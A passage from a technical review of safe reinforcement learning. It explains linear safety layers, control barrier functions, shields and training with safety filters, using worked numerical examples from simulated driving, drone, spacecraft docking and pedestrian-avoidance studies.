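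In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning only to suggest a speed, and model predictive control works out the steering and acceleration. Their method has no hard collision constraint. When a forecast shows a conflict coming too soon, the program replaces the suggested speed with a braking profile, which the controller tries to follow. In simulated intersections, with 3,000 runs per method, the collision rate was 21% lower than with model predictive control alone.

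### Hand-written rules and forecasts

The review's two other driving examples of post-optimisation do not re-optimise a trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) starts with a hand-written rule for a three-lane motorway. The gap to another car must exceed a fixed minimum distance plus the closing speed times a minimum time. With minimums of 5 m and 2 seconds, for example, a car closing at 10 m/s needs a gap of more than 25 m. If the policy's action breaks the rule, the program replaces it with hard braking, gentle braking or holding speed, depending on the time left before a collision.

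Their second safeguard is a recurrent network, which is suited to sequences and predicts the traffic several steps ahead. If a predicted state breaks the gap rule, the agent receives a large negative reward during training. This teaches the policy to avoid such states, while the hand-written rule overrides unsafe actions. In 3,000 test runs, the policy with both safeguards had fewer collisions than the one with the rule alone, but it still had some, and more in heavier traffic. Baheri and colleagues acknowledge that even one collision is unacceptable in a self-driving car.

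Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, use forecasts to block actions directly. Their car has stopped at a junction without signs or signals and can wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. For each acceleration, the program predicts where the car and the traffic will be, assuming the traffic holds its speed. It adds a margin around each vehicle that starts at 2 m and grows with time, to allow for some braking and accelerating. If the resulting regions overlap, the program blocks that acceleration. The blocking also applies during training, and they recorded no collisions in 20,000 simulated training runs.

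This is easier at the junction than when merging, because a stopped car can keep waiting, while a car on a slip road is moving towards the end of its lane.

Isele and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee, which they describe as weaker than others in the literature. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity is far from its average, whatever its distribution. In their example, the position of another car has a standard deviation of 5 m, combining 4 m from the driver's control with 3 m from noise. They allow a margin of 15 m and assume that the driver also moves 8 m out of the way. The noise would then have to exceed 23 m, or about 7.7 of its standard deviations, which has a probability of at most 1/(2 · 7.7²), or roughly 0.8% per car. The true figure is probably much lower, but the bound is far too loose to support a claim about rare accidents.

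It also assumes that other drivers behave as they did in the data and do not try to cause a crash. Isele and colleagues later tried a trained policy on a real car turning left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but their collision and distance figures come from simulation.

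## Correcting each action before it is executed: the linear safety layer

The lane-merging optimiser reworks a whole manoeuvre at once. A simpler safeguard checks each action after the policy chooses it and, if the action looks unsafe, makes the smallest correction needed. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents one that needs only three lines of code.

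The linear safety layer is meant for systems such as the cooling plant of a data centre, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. Each such quantity is called a *safety signal*. These plants often have operating records, but the people or software that ran them may not have followed a rule that anyone can write down. The method therefore learns from single steps in the records, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.

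### A prediction and a projection

From these records, Dalal and colleagues fit a model of how an action changes the safety signal:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

Here c(s) is the present reading, a is the action (a list of numbers, such as two engine thrusts), and g(s) is a list of the same length that gives the signal's sensitivity to each number. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A small neural network computes g from the state, so the sensitivities can vary in complicated ways between states, but in any one state the prediction changes linearly with the action.

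Let μ be the action that the policy proposes and C the highest acceptable reading. The safety layer then solves

minimise ½|a − μ|² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

If μ already meets the limit, the answer is μ. Otherwise, think of any change to the action as having one part along g and another at right angles to it. The part at right angles has no effect on g·a and only takes the action further from μ, so the best correction has none of it. The corrected action is therefore a = μ − λg for some number λ. The smallest sufficient correction brings the prediction exactly to the limit:

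c + g·μ − λ(g·g) = C, so λ = (c + g·μ − C)/(g·g).

One formula covers both cases:

λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C)/(g·g)).

Suppose the policy proposes μ = (1.0, 0.5), with g = (0.6, 0.8), a current reading of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5. Then g·μ = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the predicted reading is 1.2, which is 0.7 above the limit. Since g·g = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, λ is 0.7. The layer subtracts 0.7 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.42, 0.56) and executes (0.58, −0.06). The new prediction is 0.2 + 0.348 − 0.048 = 0.5, which is at the limit.

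Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that took both state and action as inputs and could represent nonlinear relationships. It also corrected unsafe actions, but each correction required a numerical search that was slow, needed careful tuning and could stop at a poor answer. The linear model replaces this search with a few multiplications.

### Four simulated tasks

The experiments used four simple tasks in a physics simulator. In two of them, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires the engines of a spaceship that has to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena without touching the walls. An episode ends as soon as the ball or the ship crosses a boundary.

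For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and fitted the sensitivities with a network of ten hidden units. They then trained three versions of DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions: alone, with a penalty for going near the boundary, and with the safety layer. For the penalty version, they tried six widths of penalty zone and kept the best for each task.

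No agent with the safety layer crossed a boundary in any of the ten training runs on any task. Agents in both other versions kept crossing, and a significant share of episodes ended in a violation whatever the width of the penalty zone. Dalal and colleagues plot these violations but do not give totals. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

The count of zero violations excludes data collection. Episodes of random actions also ended when the agent crossed a boundary, so it may have hit walls before training began. On a real plant, Dalal and colleagues expect a separate mechanism to hand control to a cautious backup at that point. The count also depends on a safety margin. The layer started correcting actions 0.1 from the edge of a cube one unit wide, and 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of the same width.

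### Where the layer can fail

The margin matters because the correction puts the predicted reading exactly at the limit, so the true reading exceeds the limit if the model underestimates it. Suppose that in the worked example the true reading includes a quadratic term that the linear model misses, equal to 0.2 times the squared length of the action. The corrected action (0.58, −0.06) then produces a reading of 0.568 instead of 0.5. Lowering the layer's limit to 0.4 would reduce the true reading to 0.458, but choosing such a margin with confidence requires a bound on the model's error, which Dalal and colleagues don't derive.

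The model also does not account for motion that continues without any action. If a = 0, it predicts no change in the signal. This is correct for the ball, whose velocity is the action, but wrong for a spaceship that is already moving towards the wall, because it keeps moving with its engines off.

Because the layer looks only one step ahead, it can also approve every action of the braking car until the car can no longer stop. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that an action can have long-term effects in general, and they limit their claim to physical systems where one or a few corrections are enough, given a reasonable margin.

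Inertia can also make the required correction impossible to carry out. A push changes a heavy object's position very little in one step, so the entries of g are small and λ becomes large. With the same μ = (1.0, 0.5), but with g = (0.06, 0.08), a present reading of 0.7 and a limit of 0.5, the predicted reading is 0.8, λ is 30, and the formula gives (−0.8, −1.9). If each engine accepts only values between −1 and 1, as on the spaceship, the second value is out of range. Even full reverse on both engines, (−1, −1), gives a reading of 0.56, so no available action meets the limit. The layer's optimisation problem has no bounds on the action, and the proof of the formula assumes that a solution exists.

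With several safety signals, the layer calculates a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This assumes that at most one limit is active, meaning that the corrected action touches at most one of them. Suppose a robot is heading into a corner at velocity (1, 1), and each wall allows a speed of at most 0.2 towards it. Correcting for one wall gives (0.2, 1), which still breaks the other limit, while the correct action is (0.2, 0.2). Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble near corners in their tasks. As alternatives, they mention a general solver that handles all the limits together and a single signal for the distance to the nearest wall.

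Picking the largest λ can fail even when only one limit is active. Let the action be a single number, with μ = 1. One signal requires a ≤ 0, and another, with a tenth of the sensitivity, requires 0.1a ≤ 0.05, so a ≤ 0.5. λ is 1 for the first signal and 5 for the second, so the layer corrects for the second, executes 0.5 and breaks the first limit. This case is missed because the other limits are evaluated in the published proof at the corrected action, while the formula uses the original one. Comparing λ times the length of g, the distance the action must move, gives the right choice. The error probably did no harm in the four tasks, where every signal was a distance to a wall and the sensitivities were likely to be similar.

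Finally, the safety layer itself depends on a learned model, which Tambon and colleagues warned about. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also notes that safeguards learned from experience are less accurate than those derived from knowledge of the environment. Testing the model on fresh data may not show whether the safety layer will work well. When Dalal and colleagues recorded episodes that each repeated one random action, the network predicted the signal more accurately, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the average error.

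### Slowing down near the edge: control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* addresses the short foresight by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. (The barrier functions in the section on the classification instead grow without limit at the edge.) The controller may choose only actions for which

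h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(s),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. In each step, the system may use up at most a fraction η of its remaining margin. With η = 0.2 and a margin of 10, the next values must be at least 8, 6.4 and 5.12, and the lower bound never reaches zero. Setting η = 1 only requires the next state to be in the safe set, and η = 0 forbids any loss of margin.

The condition guarantees safety only if every state in the set has at least one available action that satisfies it. For the braking car, h = D − v²/10 passes this test because full braking keeps h constant. Using the distance D alone as h fails because it does not account for the distance the car needs to stop.

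Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, put this condition into a layer much like that of Dalal and colleagues. They start from a rough model of the machine, which includes how it moves when no action is taken. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to data and gives an error margin at each point, then estimates what the rough model gets wrong. At every step, the program finds the smallest correction b to the policy's action a:

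minimise |b| + Kε subject to h_low ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − ε,

with a + b inside the range that the motors can deliver. The value h_low is a pessimistic prediction of h in the next state. If the model predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the program might count on only 4.2, two standard deviations lower. As data accumulates, the standard deviation shrinks and the layer interferes less.

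The slack variable ε handles cases where no available action meets the condition. If some action does, ε is zero. Otherwise, because K is very large (Cheng and colleagues suggest 10¹²), the program keeps the shortfall as small as possible. The system may then leave the safe set, but if the shortfall never exceeds ε, h cannot fall below −ε/η. With η = 0.2, for example, a shortfall of 0.1 at every step can push h towards −0.5. A smaller η makes the system approach the edge more gently but allows a larger overshoot for the same shortfall. The bound requires the shortfall to stay within ε throughout the enlarged set, which the designer would have to check.

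Cheng and colleagues tested the layer in two simulations. In the first, a pendulum had to balance upright without tilting more than one radian. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. In the second, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 m from its neighbours, whose behaviour it could predict only crudely. The researchers paired the layer with DDPG and TRPO, another standard algorithm. With the layer, neither algorithm left the safe set during training on either task. Without it, both left the safe set on the pendulum task, and almost all their runs with the cars included collisions, even late in training. DDPG with the layer stayed safe on the car task even though it never learned to drive well, which suggests that safety did not depend on successful learning.

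Under their theorem, the system stays in the safe set with a chosen probability, provided that the correction is always feasible. An interval of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence at a single state, but the argument needs the interval to hold at every state in a run. Having the same confidence for the whole run would need a wider interval.

The larger assumption is that someone supplies a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues concede is hard to compute. Without one, the slack variable only limits the severity of safety violations.

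### Working backwards from failure: shields

A *shield* blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Building one includes computing the safe set, which is possible because the shield works on a model with finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment can do anything the model allows, and it wins if it ever forces a failure.

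Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to calculate the set of safe states. The program first marks the failure states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into a dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the shield permits an action only if every possible response leaves the system inside it. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

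Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and take the level to 99. When the level is low, it holds the valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

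Checking only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, since the level could rise to 99 at most. The valve would then have to stay open, and a second later the tank could hold 101 litres. The shield avoids this because the program has already traced the overflow back to the decision to open the valve. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

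A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and a *post-shield* replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, while a pre-shield needs one that can restrict its choices to the list. Both intervene only when necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that after any action their shield blocks, some behaviour of the environment allowed by the model could make failure unavoidable.

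They also tested shields in small grid worlds, an Atari game and a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

If the model is right and the system starts in the safe set, the agent always has a safe action available, so infeasible corrections cannot arise. But a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model leaves out, as Könighofer and colleagues point out. If the tank's pump could deliver 3 litres a second instead of the 2 that the model assumes, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could raise the level to 102.

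### When no action is completely safe

Planning for the worst case can also leave no safe states, for instance when a delivery drone flies among aircraft that may move in any way. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues suggest adding probabilities to the model and accepting a small risk, usually over a fixed number of steps.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) provide software for this in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. For every state and action, the software computes the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If there are none, it allows those with the lowest risk, much as Cheng and colleagues' program accepts the smallest shortfall.

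The first test used a grid where the agent may slip into lava, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents fell in only a few times during training, whereas the unshielded agent still fell in after it had learned to collect a reasonable reward. In a second grid, the agent had to reach its goal without being caught by an opponent that patrolled a fixed route. The shield was designed for an opponent that might make the worst possible moves, and its threshold was zero. The shielded agent learned to avoid the opponent consistently, but the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to do so.

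A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails 10% of the time, and the total risk should stay at or below 10%. A shield that evaluates each action separately allows the risky one at every step, because the agent could still act safely from then on. Taking it all four times gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To keep the total at 10%, the shield has to keep track of whether the agent has already taken the risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add information to the state and report a strict guarantee during both training and testing, provided that the parts of the environment that matter for safety are known.

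Model size is the other obstacle. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle models with billions of states, and designers can shrink a model by leaving out details irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. But a robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and dividing each into 100 levels gives 100¹², or 10²⁴, states. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores every state separately, which restricts it to small problems. Someone also has to write the model unless the task is one of their grid worlds. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real robots need safety rules defined over continuous states and actions.

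## Training with the safety layer in place: a proof and its conditions

A safety layer sometimes overrules the policy, which can reduce reward. Oh and colleagues, who call the layer a safety filter, prove that if a policy trains with a good enough layer in place, it will in the long run achieve as much reward as the best safe policy. If an engineer adds the same layer only after training, the result can be just as safe but perform badly.

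### A shortcut and a detour

A delivery robot can cross a frozen pond or walk around it. Crossing earns 10 points, but the ice then breaks. Walking around earns 6 points, and standing still earns 0. If the robot tries to cross, a filter makes it stand still instead.

If the robot trains without the filter and the reward includes no penalty for falling in, it learns to cross, because crossing earns 10 and walking around earns 6. When an engineer then adds the filter, the robot keeps proposing to cross, the filter blocks it each time, and the robot earns 0. If the filter is in place from the start, crossing earns 0 during training too, so the robot learns to walk around and earns 6.

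No safe policy can earn more than 6 points. Any safe method loses the other 4 because of the safety requirement itself. The engineer could also have taught the robot the detour without a filter, by subtracting 100 points whenever the ice breaks, but the robot would have had to fall in to learn to avoid the ice.

### The theorem and its proof

Oh and colleagues use the strict definition of safety, under which no run may ever enter the failure set. They take the largest safe set and call an action safe if every state it might lead to lies in that set. A *perfect filter* outputs a safe action whatever the policy proposes, and leaves the proposal unchanged if it is already safe.

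The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. A filter that sent the robot around the pond would also be perfect, and the robot would earn 6 even if the filter were added after training. A filter added after training can therefore do well or badly, and the theorem does not cover this case.

With the filter running, the agent proposes an action *a* in state *s*, and the world responds to the filtered action φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues treat this as a new decision process, the *filtered process*, and prove three things about it:

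1. Every training run stays in the safe set, whichever learning algorithm the engineer uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy in the real one.

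The first claim follows by induction, because the run starts in the safe set and each filtered action keeps it there. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards.

The third uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state as the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. For an agent restricted to safe actions, it is

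V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)] }.

In the filtered process, the maximum is taken over all proposals, and each proposal has the value of the action the filter turns it into. The filter outputs only safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so both maxima are taken over the same actions. At the pond, the safe actions are worth 6 and 0, and the three proposals are worth 0, 6 and 0, so both maxima are 6. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values in the two processes are equal. A policy also earns the same in the filtered process as in the real one with its filter attached, which completes the proof.

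Oh and colleagues call the policy agnostic to the filter, meaning that the learning algorithm needs no information about the filter, but it must still run during training.

### Two tasks for a simulated car

The experiments use a small two-wheel-drive car from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, also inside a wall, the car gets more reward for following a circle faster and more closely. Crossing the wall or hitting a pillar counts as a violation.

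Exact methods for computing the largest safe set are impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's sensors deliver 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other. Oh and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that avoids failure as well as it can, and built two approximate filters around it. The *value-based* filter uses a network to estimate whether the car is still safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action if the car can come almost to a stop without a violation, since the wall and pillars do not move and a stopped car stays safe.

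The researchers trained the policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm used for the lane-merging policy. They compared them with unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps expected cost within a budget. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The car had no violations in either task with the rollout-based filter, and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than with either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same return as plain SAC, while CPO took much longer to reach that level. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned a clearly higher return than all the others, even after CPO had run to convergence.

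The Circle result goes beyond what the theorem predicts. An unfiltered policy could choose exactly the same actions as a filtered one, so a filter cannot raise the best achievable return. Plain SAC must therefore have learned a worse policy than it could have.

The count of zero covers only the task policy's training and excludes any violations while the backup policy trained. That earlier phase took two million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator while the car drives, which is easy to provide when the car is simulated. The comparison with CPO is also uneven. Oh and colleagues state that all methods had networks of the same capacity, but their appendix lists 64 units per layer for CPO and 256 for the others.

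### When the conditions do not hold

Neither of these filters is perfect. The rollout-based one rejects a safe action whenever its backup policy fails to find the way out. The proof can be adapted to an imperfect filter, but the policy then converges to the best behaviour the filter allows, which may be much worse than the best safe behaviour. If an overcautious filter also blocked the path around the pond, the best return would be 0.

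Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) recorded an extreme case in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained simulated spacecraft to dock with another craft, using several types of filter. In one three-dimensional set-up, policies trained without a filter, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80% of test runs. With one filter switched on, the same policies docked in 3%, and the filter intervened at every step. Policies trained with this filter also docked in only 3% of runs, so training could not make up for how restrictive the filter was.

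The theorem does not apply if the largest safe set is empty, as it can be for the delivery drone in the previous section. Random disturbances with no upper limit, such as noise that follows a bell curve, can also make the set empty.

Training must also start inside the safe set. A simulator can discard unsuitable starting states, but someone has to return a real machine to a safe state after every episode.

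Finally, the world and the filter must both stay the same. Suppose the brakes of the car in the first section wear, and its maximum deceleration falls from 5 to 4.5 m/s². The old filter still lets the car travel at 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the obstacle, and full braking from there ends in a collision at √(20² − 2 · 4.5 · 40), or about 6 m/s. A filter that learns while in use also breaks this condition. The barrier-function layer of Cheng and colleagues interferes less as data accumulates, so the process that the policy is learning keeps changing.

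Even when all these conditions hold, the result describes the limit of long training and does not specify how long training takes. It also depends on an algorithm that provably converges. Such proofs exist for simple cases, such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, but usually not for large neural networks.

### A drone with and without the filter in training

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies with and without a filter and then tested all of them with it, a comparison missing from the Safety Gymnasium experiments. A simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, earning up to one point at each of 250 steps. The position limits cut off the outer 5% of the figure, so a drone that followed it perfectly would break them. The filter used model predictive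 control to check that a safe plan existed after every action.

A policy trained without the filter averaged 222 points on its own but only 200 once the filter was added. A policy trained with the filter averaged 214. The same pattern appeared in the pond example, though the loss here is much smaller.

Adding the filter only after training also caused *chattering*, in which the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, the filter keeps blocking them, and the machine jerks back and forth. A car might accelerate towards an obstacle, brake when the filter overrides the policy, then accelerate again as soon as it has room. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the rate of change of the drone's commands as 16.4 for the policy trained without the filter and 7.5 for the one trained with it.

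A penalty achieved much of this without a filter in training. When the researchers subtracted 0.1 points for every step that broke a limit, the resulting policy scored 210 with the late filter, and its commands changed even more slowly, at 4.7. The remaining gap of 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 across training runs and starting positions.

The filter made a far larger difference to safety during training. The drone broke a limit in 83% of training steps without the filter, 67% with only the penalty, and 0.22% with the filter. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policy needed fewer steps.

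The filtered policies also had the advantage of starting episodes only from states that the filter had confirmed as safe. Hamilton and colleagues warn against comparisons in which only the safe method gets easier starting states. When they repeated earlier studies without such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did test each change separately, and found that safe starting states improved learning considerably. The best results came from combining safe starts with the filter and a penalty for triggering it.

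They then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of a possible 375 points. The policies trained without it scored 264 with no penalty and 312 with a penalty of one point per violation. The filter relied on its model's error staying below 0.05, but the researchers had measured errors of up to 0.13 and treated the largest as outliers. In the noisy simulator used for training, the drone still broke a limit in 6% of steps with the filter on.

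*Learning When to Act* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its policy also decides how long to wait before the next control update, and longer waits save communication. Without the filter and the penalty for triggering it, the average wait was 21% to 46% shorter on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor. The test removed both together, so it does not separate their effects.

### Policies that depend on the filter

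The drone policy scored 214 with its filter but only 31 without it. The theorem allows this because it applies to the policy and filter together. Suppose the car is 41 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and its filter brakes fully whenever the next state would be unsafe. A policy that proposes full throttle there gets the same result as one that proposes full braking. Both can be optimal in the filtered process, but only the one that proposes braking is safe if the filter fails.

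Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how often such dependence develops. They tested each finished policy 100 times each with the filter on and off. The table gives the share of successful dockings in two dimensions for one filter, which switches to a backup controller at the last moment. The learning algorithm was PPO, also used for the drone, and each row averages ten agents.

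| Training | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Filter, penalty for triggering it | 73% | 46% |
| Filter, learning from the corrected action | 2% | 0% |

In the first row, adding a filter after training nearly tripled the success rate. The policies had been approaching too fast, and the filter helped them dock by slowing them down. Adding a filter after training hurts when its replacement actions interfere with the task, as they did on the pond.

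The second row again shows that a penalty can work well. Policies trained with a penalty docked about as often as those trained with the filter, and they did not need the filter after training. However, they had to break the speed limit during training to learn this, which is harmless only in simulation.

Penalising interventions reduced dependence on the filter in some set-ups, but not reliably. The size of the penalty may partly explain this. The penalty was at least 0.1 points per step for speeding but only 0.001 for triggering the filter, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work. On the drone, increasing the penalty for corrections tenfold raised the score without the filter from 31 to 211, but the drone still broke some limits when it flew unfiltered.

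An agent can also depend on the filter even if its success rate stays high without it. Agents trained with a filter that used a precomputed safe set, but with no penalty for interventions, still docked in 83% of runs after the filter was switched off. However, they exceeded the speed limit for about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs and exceeded the limit for about one step.

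Agents did not come to depend on the filter in every task. When the task was to keep a pendulum upright, PPO agents trained with the filter did equally well without it, unless they had learned from corrected actions. The reward already favoured staying upright, and by the end of training these agents no longer triggered the filter. In the docking tasks, the outcome varied between agents that differed only in their random seed.

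### Which action the algorithm learns from

In the last row of the table, the program recorded the action that the filter executed instead of the one that the policy had proposed. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that, as a result, the agents explored too little near the limits. More fundamentally, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that the program must record the proposed action for algorithms such as PPO, because these learn from their own policy's choices.

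The same distinction matters in Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that each action leads to and then picks the action with the highest estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that moving this action to the nearest safe one can give a poor result. Suppose that actions are numbers from 0 to 10 and that those up to 4 are safe. The estimates are 9 for action 7, 2 for action 4 and 6 for action 1. The policy picks action 7 and the filter changes it to action 4, which has a lower estimate than action 1. The paper's solution is to pick the safe action with the highest estimate, which is action 1 in this example.

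The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the program records proposals. When the program does so, proposing 7 leads to the same result as action 4, so the estimate for 7 falls to 2 and the policy switches to action 1. Gros and colleagues consider estimates learned only from safe actions. In that case, the estimate for 7 is a guess that experience never corrects.

Other algorithms adjust the policy's output a little at a time, in whichever direction is expected to increase reward. With these algorithms, the filter can hide differences between proposed actions. In the worked example for the linear safety layer, the filter changed the proposal (1.0, 0.5) to (0.58, −0.06). It changes the more dangerous proposal (1.6, 1.3) to the same action, which earns the same reward, so nothing pushes the policy towards the milder proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this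 *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

Gros and colleagues prove that the adjustment must account for the filter, or learning can move in the wrong direction. In the same example, the signal's sensitivity to the action is g = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the estimates favour more thrust from the first engine, a change in the direction (1, 0). The filter would cancel the part of this change along g, which is (0.36, 0.48). Removing that part leaves (0.64, −0.48), which moves the action along the limit.

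The engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last layer of the policy, which lets the learning algorithm account for the correction directly. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this version matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

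The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is the square of the correction's length, the two proposals above lose 0.49 and 2.89 points, which encourages the policy to move towards the safe set. With a perfect filter, this does not change the best achievable return, since the policy can propose the corrected action itself and avoid the penalty. In practice, a large penalty can still reduce performance. On the drone, multiplying it by 100 lowered the score with the filter from 214 to 202. PPO varies its actions at random during training, so a policy that flies close to a limit will sometimes trigger the filter, and a heavy penalty may make it stay further from the limit than it needs to.

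## Acting on the model's own uncertainty: avoiding pedestrians

Safety filters need a safe set or a model of the surroundings, and neither is available for a pavement full of people. A robot can instead learn from experience to predict collisions, but the predictor may be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) estimates how reliable each prediction is and has the robot avoid motions whose predictions are unreliable.

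The aim is to estimate model uncertainty, which more data would reduce, rather than outcome uncertainty, such as whether a pedestrian will turn left or right.

### A hundred predictions for each motion

The robot chooses between 11 short motions, each with a different heading. For every motion, five recurrent networks estimate the probability of a collision from the pedestrian's size and recent movements and the robot's own recent actions. Each network makes the estimate 20 times, with a random 30% or so of its units switched off each time. Engineers normally use this technique, called *dropout*, only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few units. Leaving it on after training makes the network slightly different on each run. Collecting the hundred samples took 32 ms per step on average.

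The program then picks the motion with the lowest value of

λ_v · variance + λ_c · mean + λ_g · time to goal,

where the mean and variance are those of the hundred estimates. By the end of training, the weights are 200, 25 and 2. The robot carries out one step of the chosen motion and then plans again, as in model predictive control.

Suppose motion A has a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.02, and reaches the goal in 4 seconds. Its cost is 4 + 2.5 + 8 = 14.5. Motion B has a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.001, and takes 5 seconds, so its cost is 0.2 + 3.75 + 10 = 13.95. The robot chooses B, although it is slower and has the higher predicted risk. Without the variance term, the robot would choose A, because A's cost would be 10.5 and B's would be 13.75.

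A variance of 0.02 could mean that four networks estimate the risk at 2% to 5% while the fifth estimates it at 38%. The fifth network may have learned something that the others missed, or it may be wrong, but the robot avoids the motion in either case.

The estimates add much less to the cost when they agree that an outcome is uncertain than when they disagree. If all hundred estimates are 0.5, the variance is zero and the risk adds 12.5 to the cost. If fifty are 0 and fifty are 1, the mean is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value, and adds another 50.

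These are penalties, not limits, as in the lane-merging optimiser. A motion certain to end in a collision has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. It costs 25 plus the cost of its travel time, so the robot would choose it over a safe detour that takes more than 12.5 seconds longer. Lütjens and colleagues note that the weights must keep the cost of a predicted collision above the cost of reaching the goal.

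### Why the networks disagree

Each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own sample of the recorded episodes, drawn with replacement (*bootstrapping*). A sample as large as the original set contains about 63% of the distinct episodes, some of them more than once.

If the data include 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian crossing from the right, each network trains on about 630 of them, and all the networks learn to make similar predictions. A single encounter with a cyclist is missing from about 37% of the samples, so on average about two of the five networks never train on it. If the data include no cyclists, training never corrects any network's output for one. The output then depends on the random starting weights and on what each network learned from other cases.

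Lütjens and colleagues checked this with a small network trained only on obstacles to the right. When an obstacle was on the left, the network wrongly predicted that some headings towards it were safe, but the variance was high in that direction.

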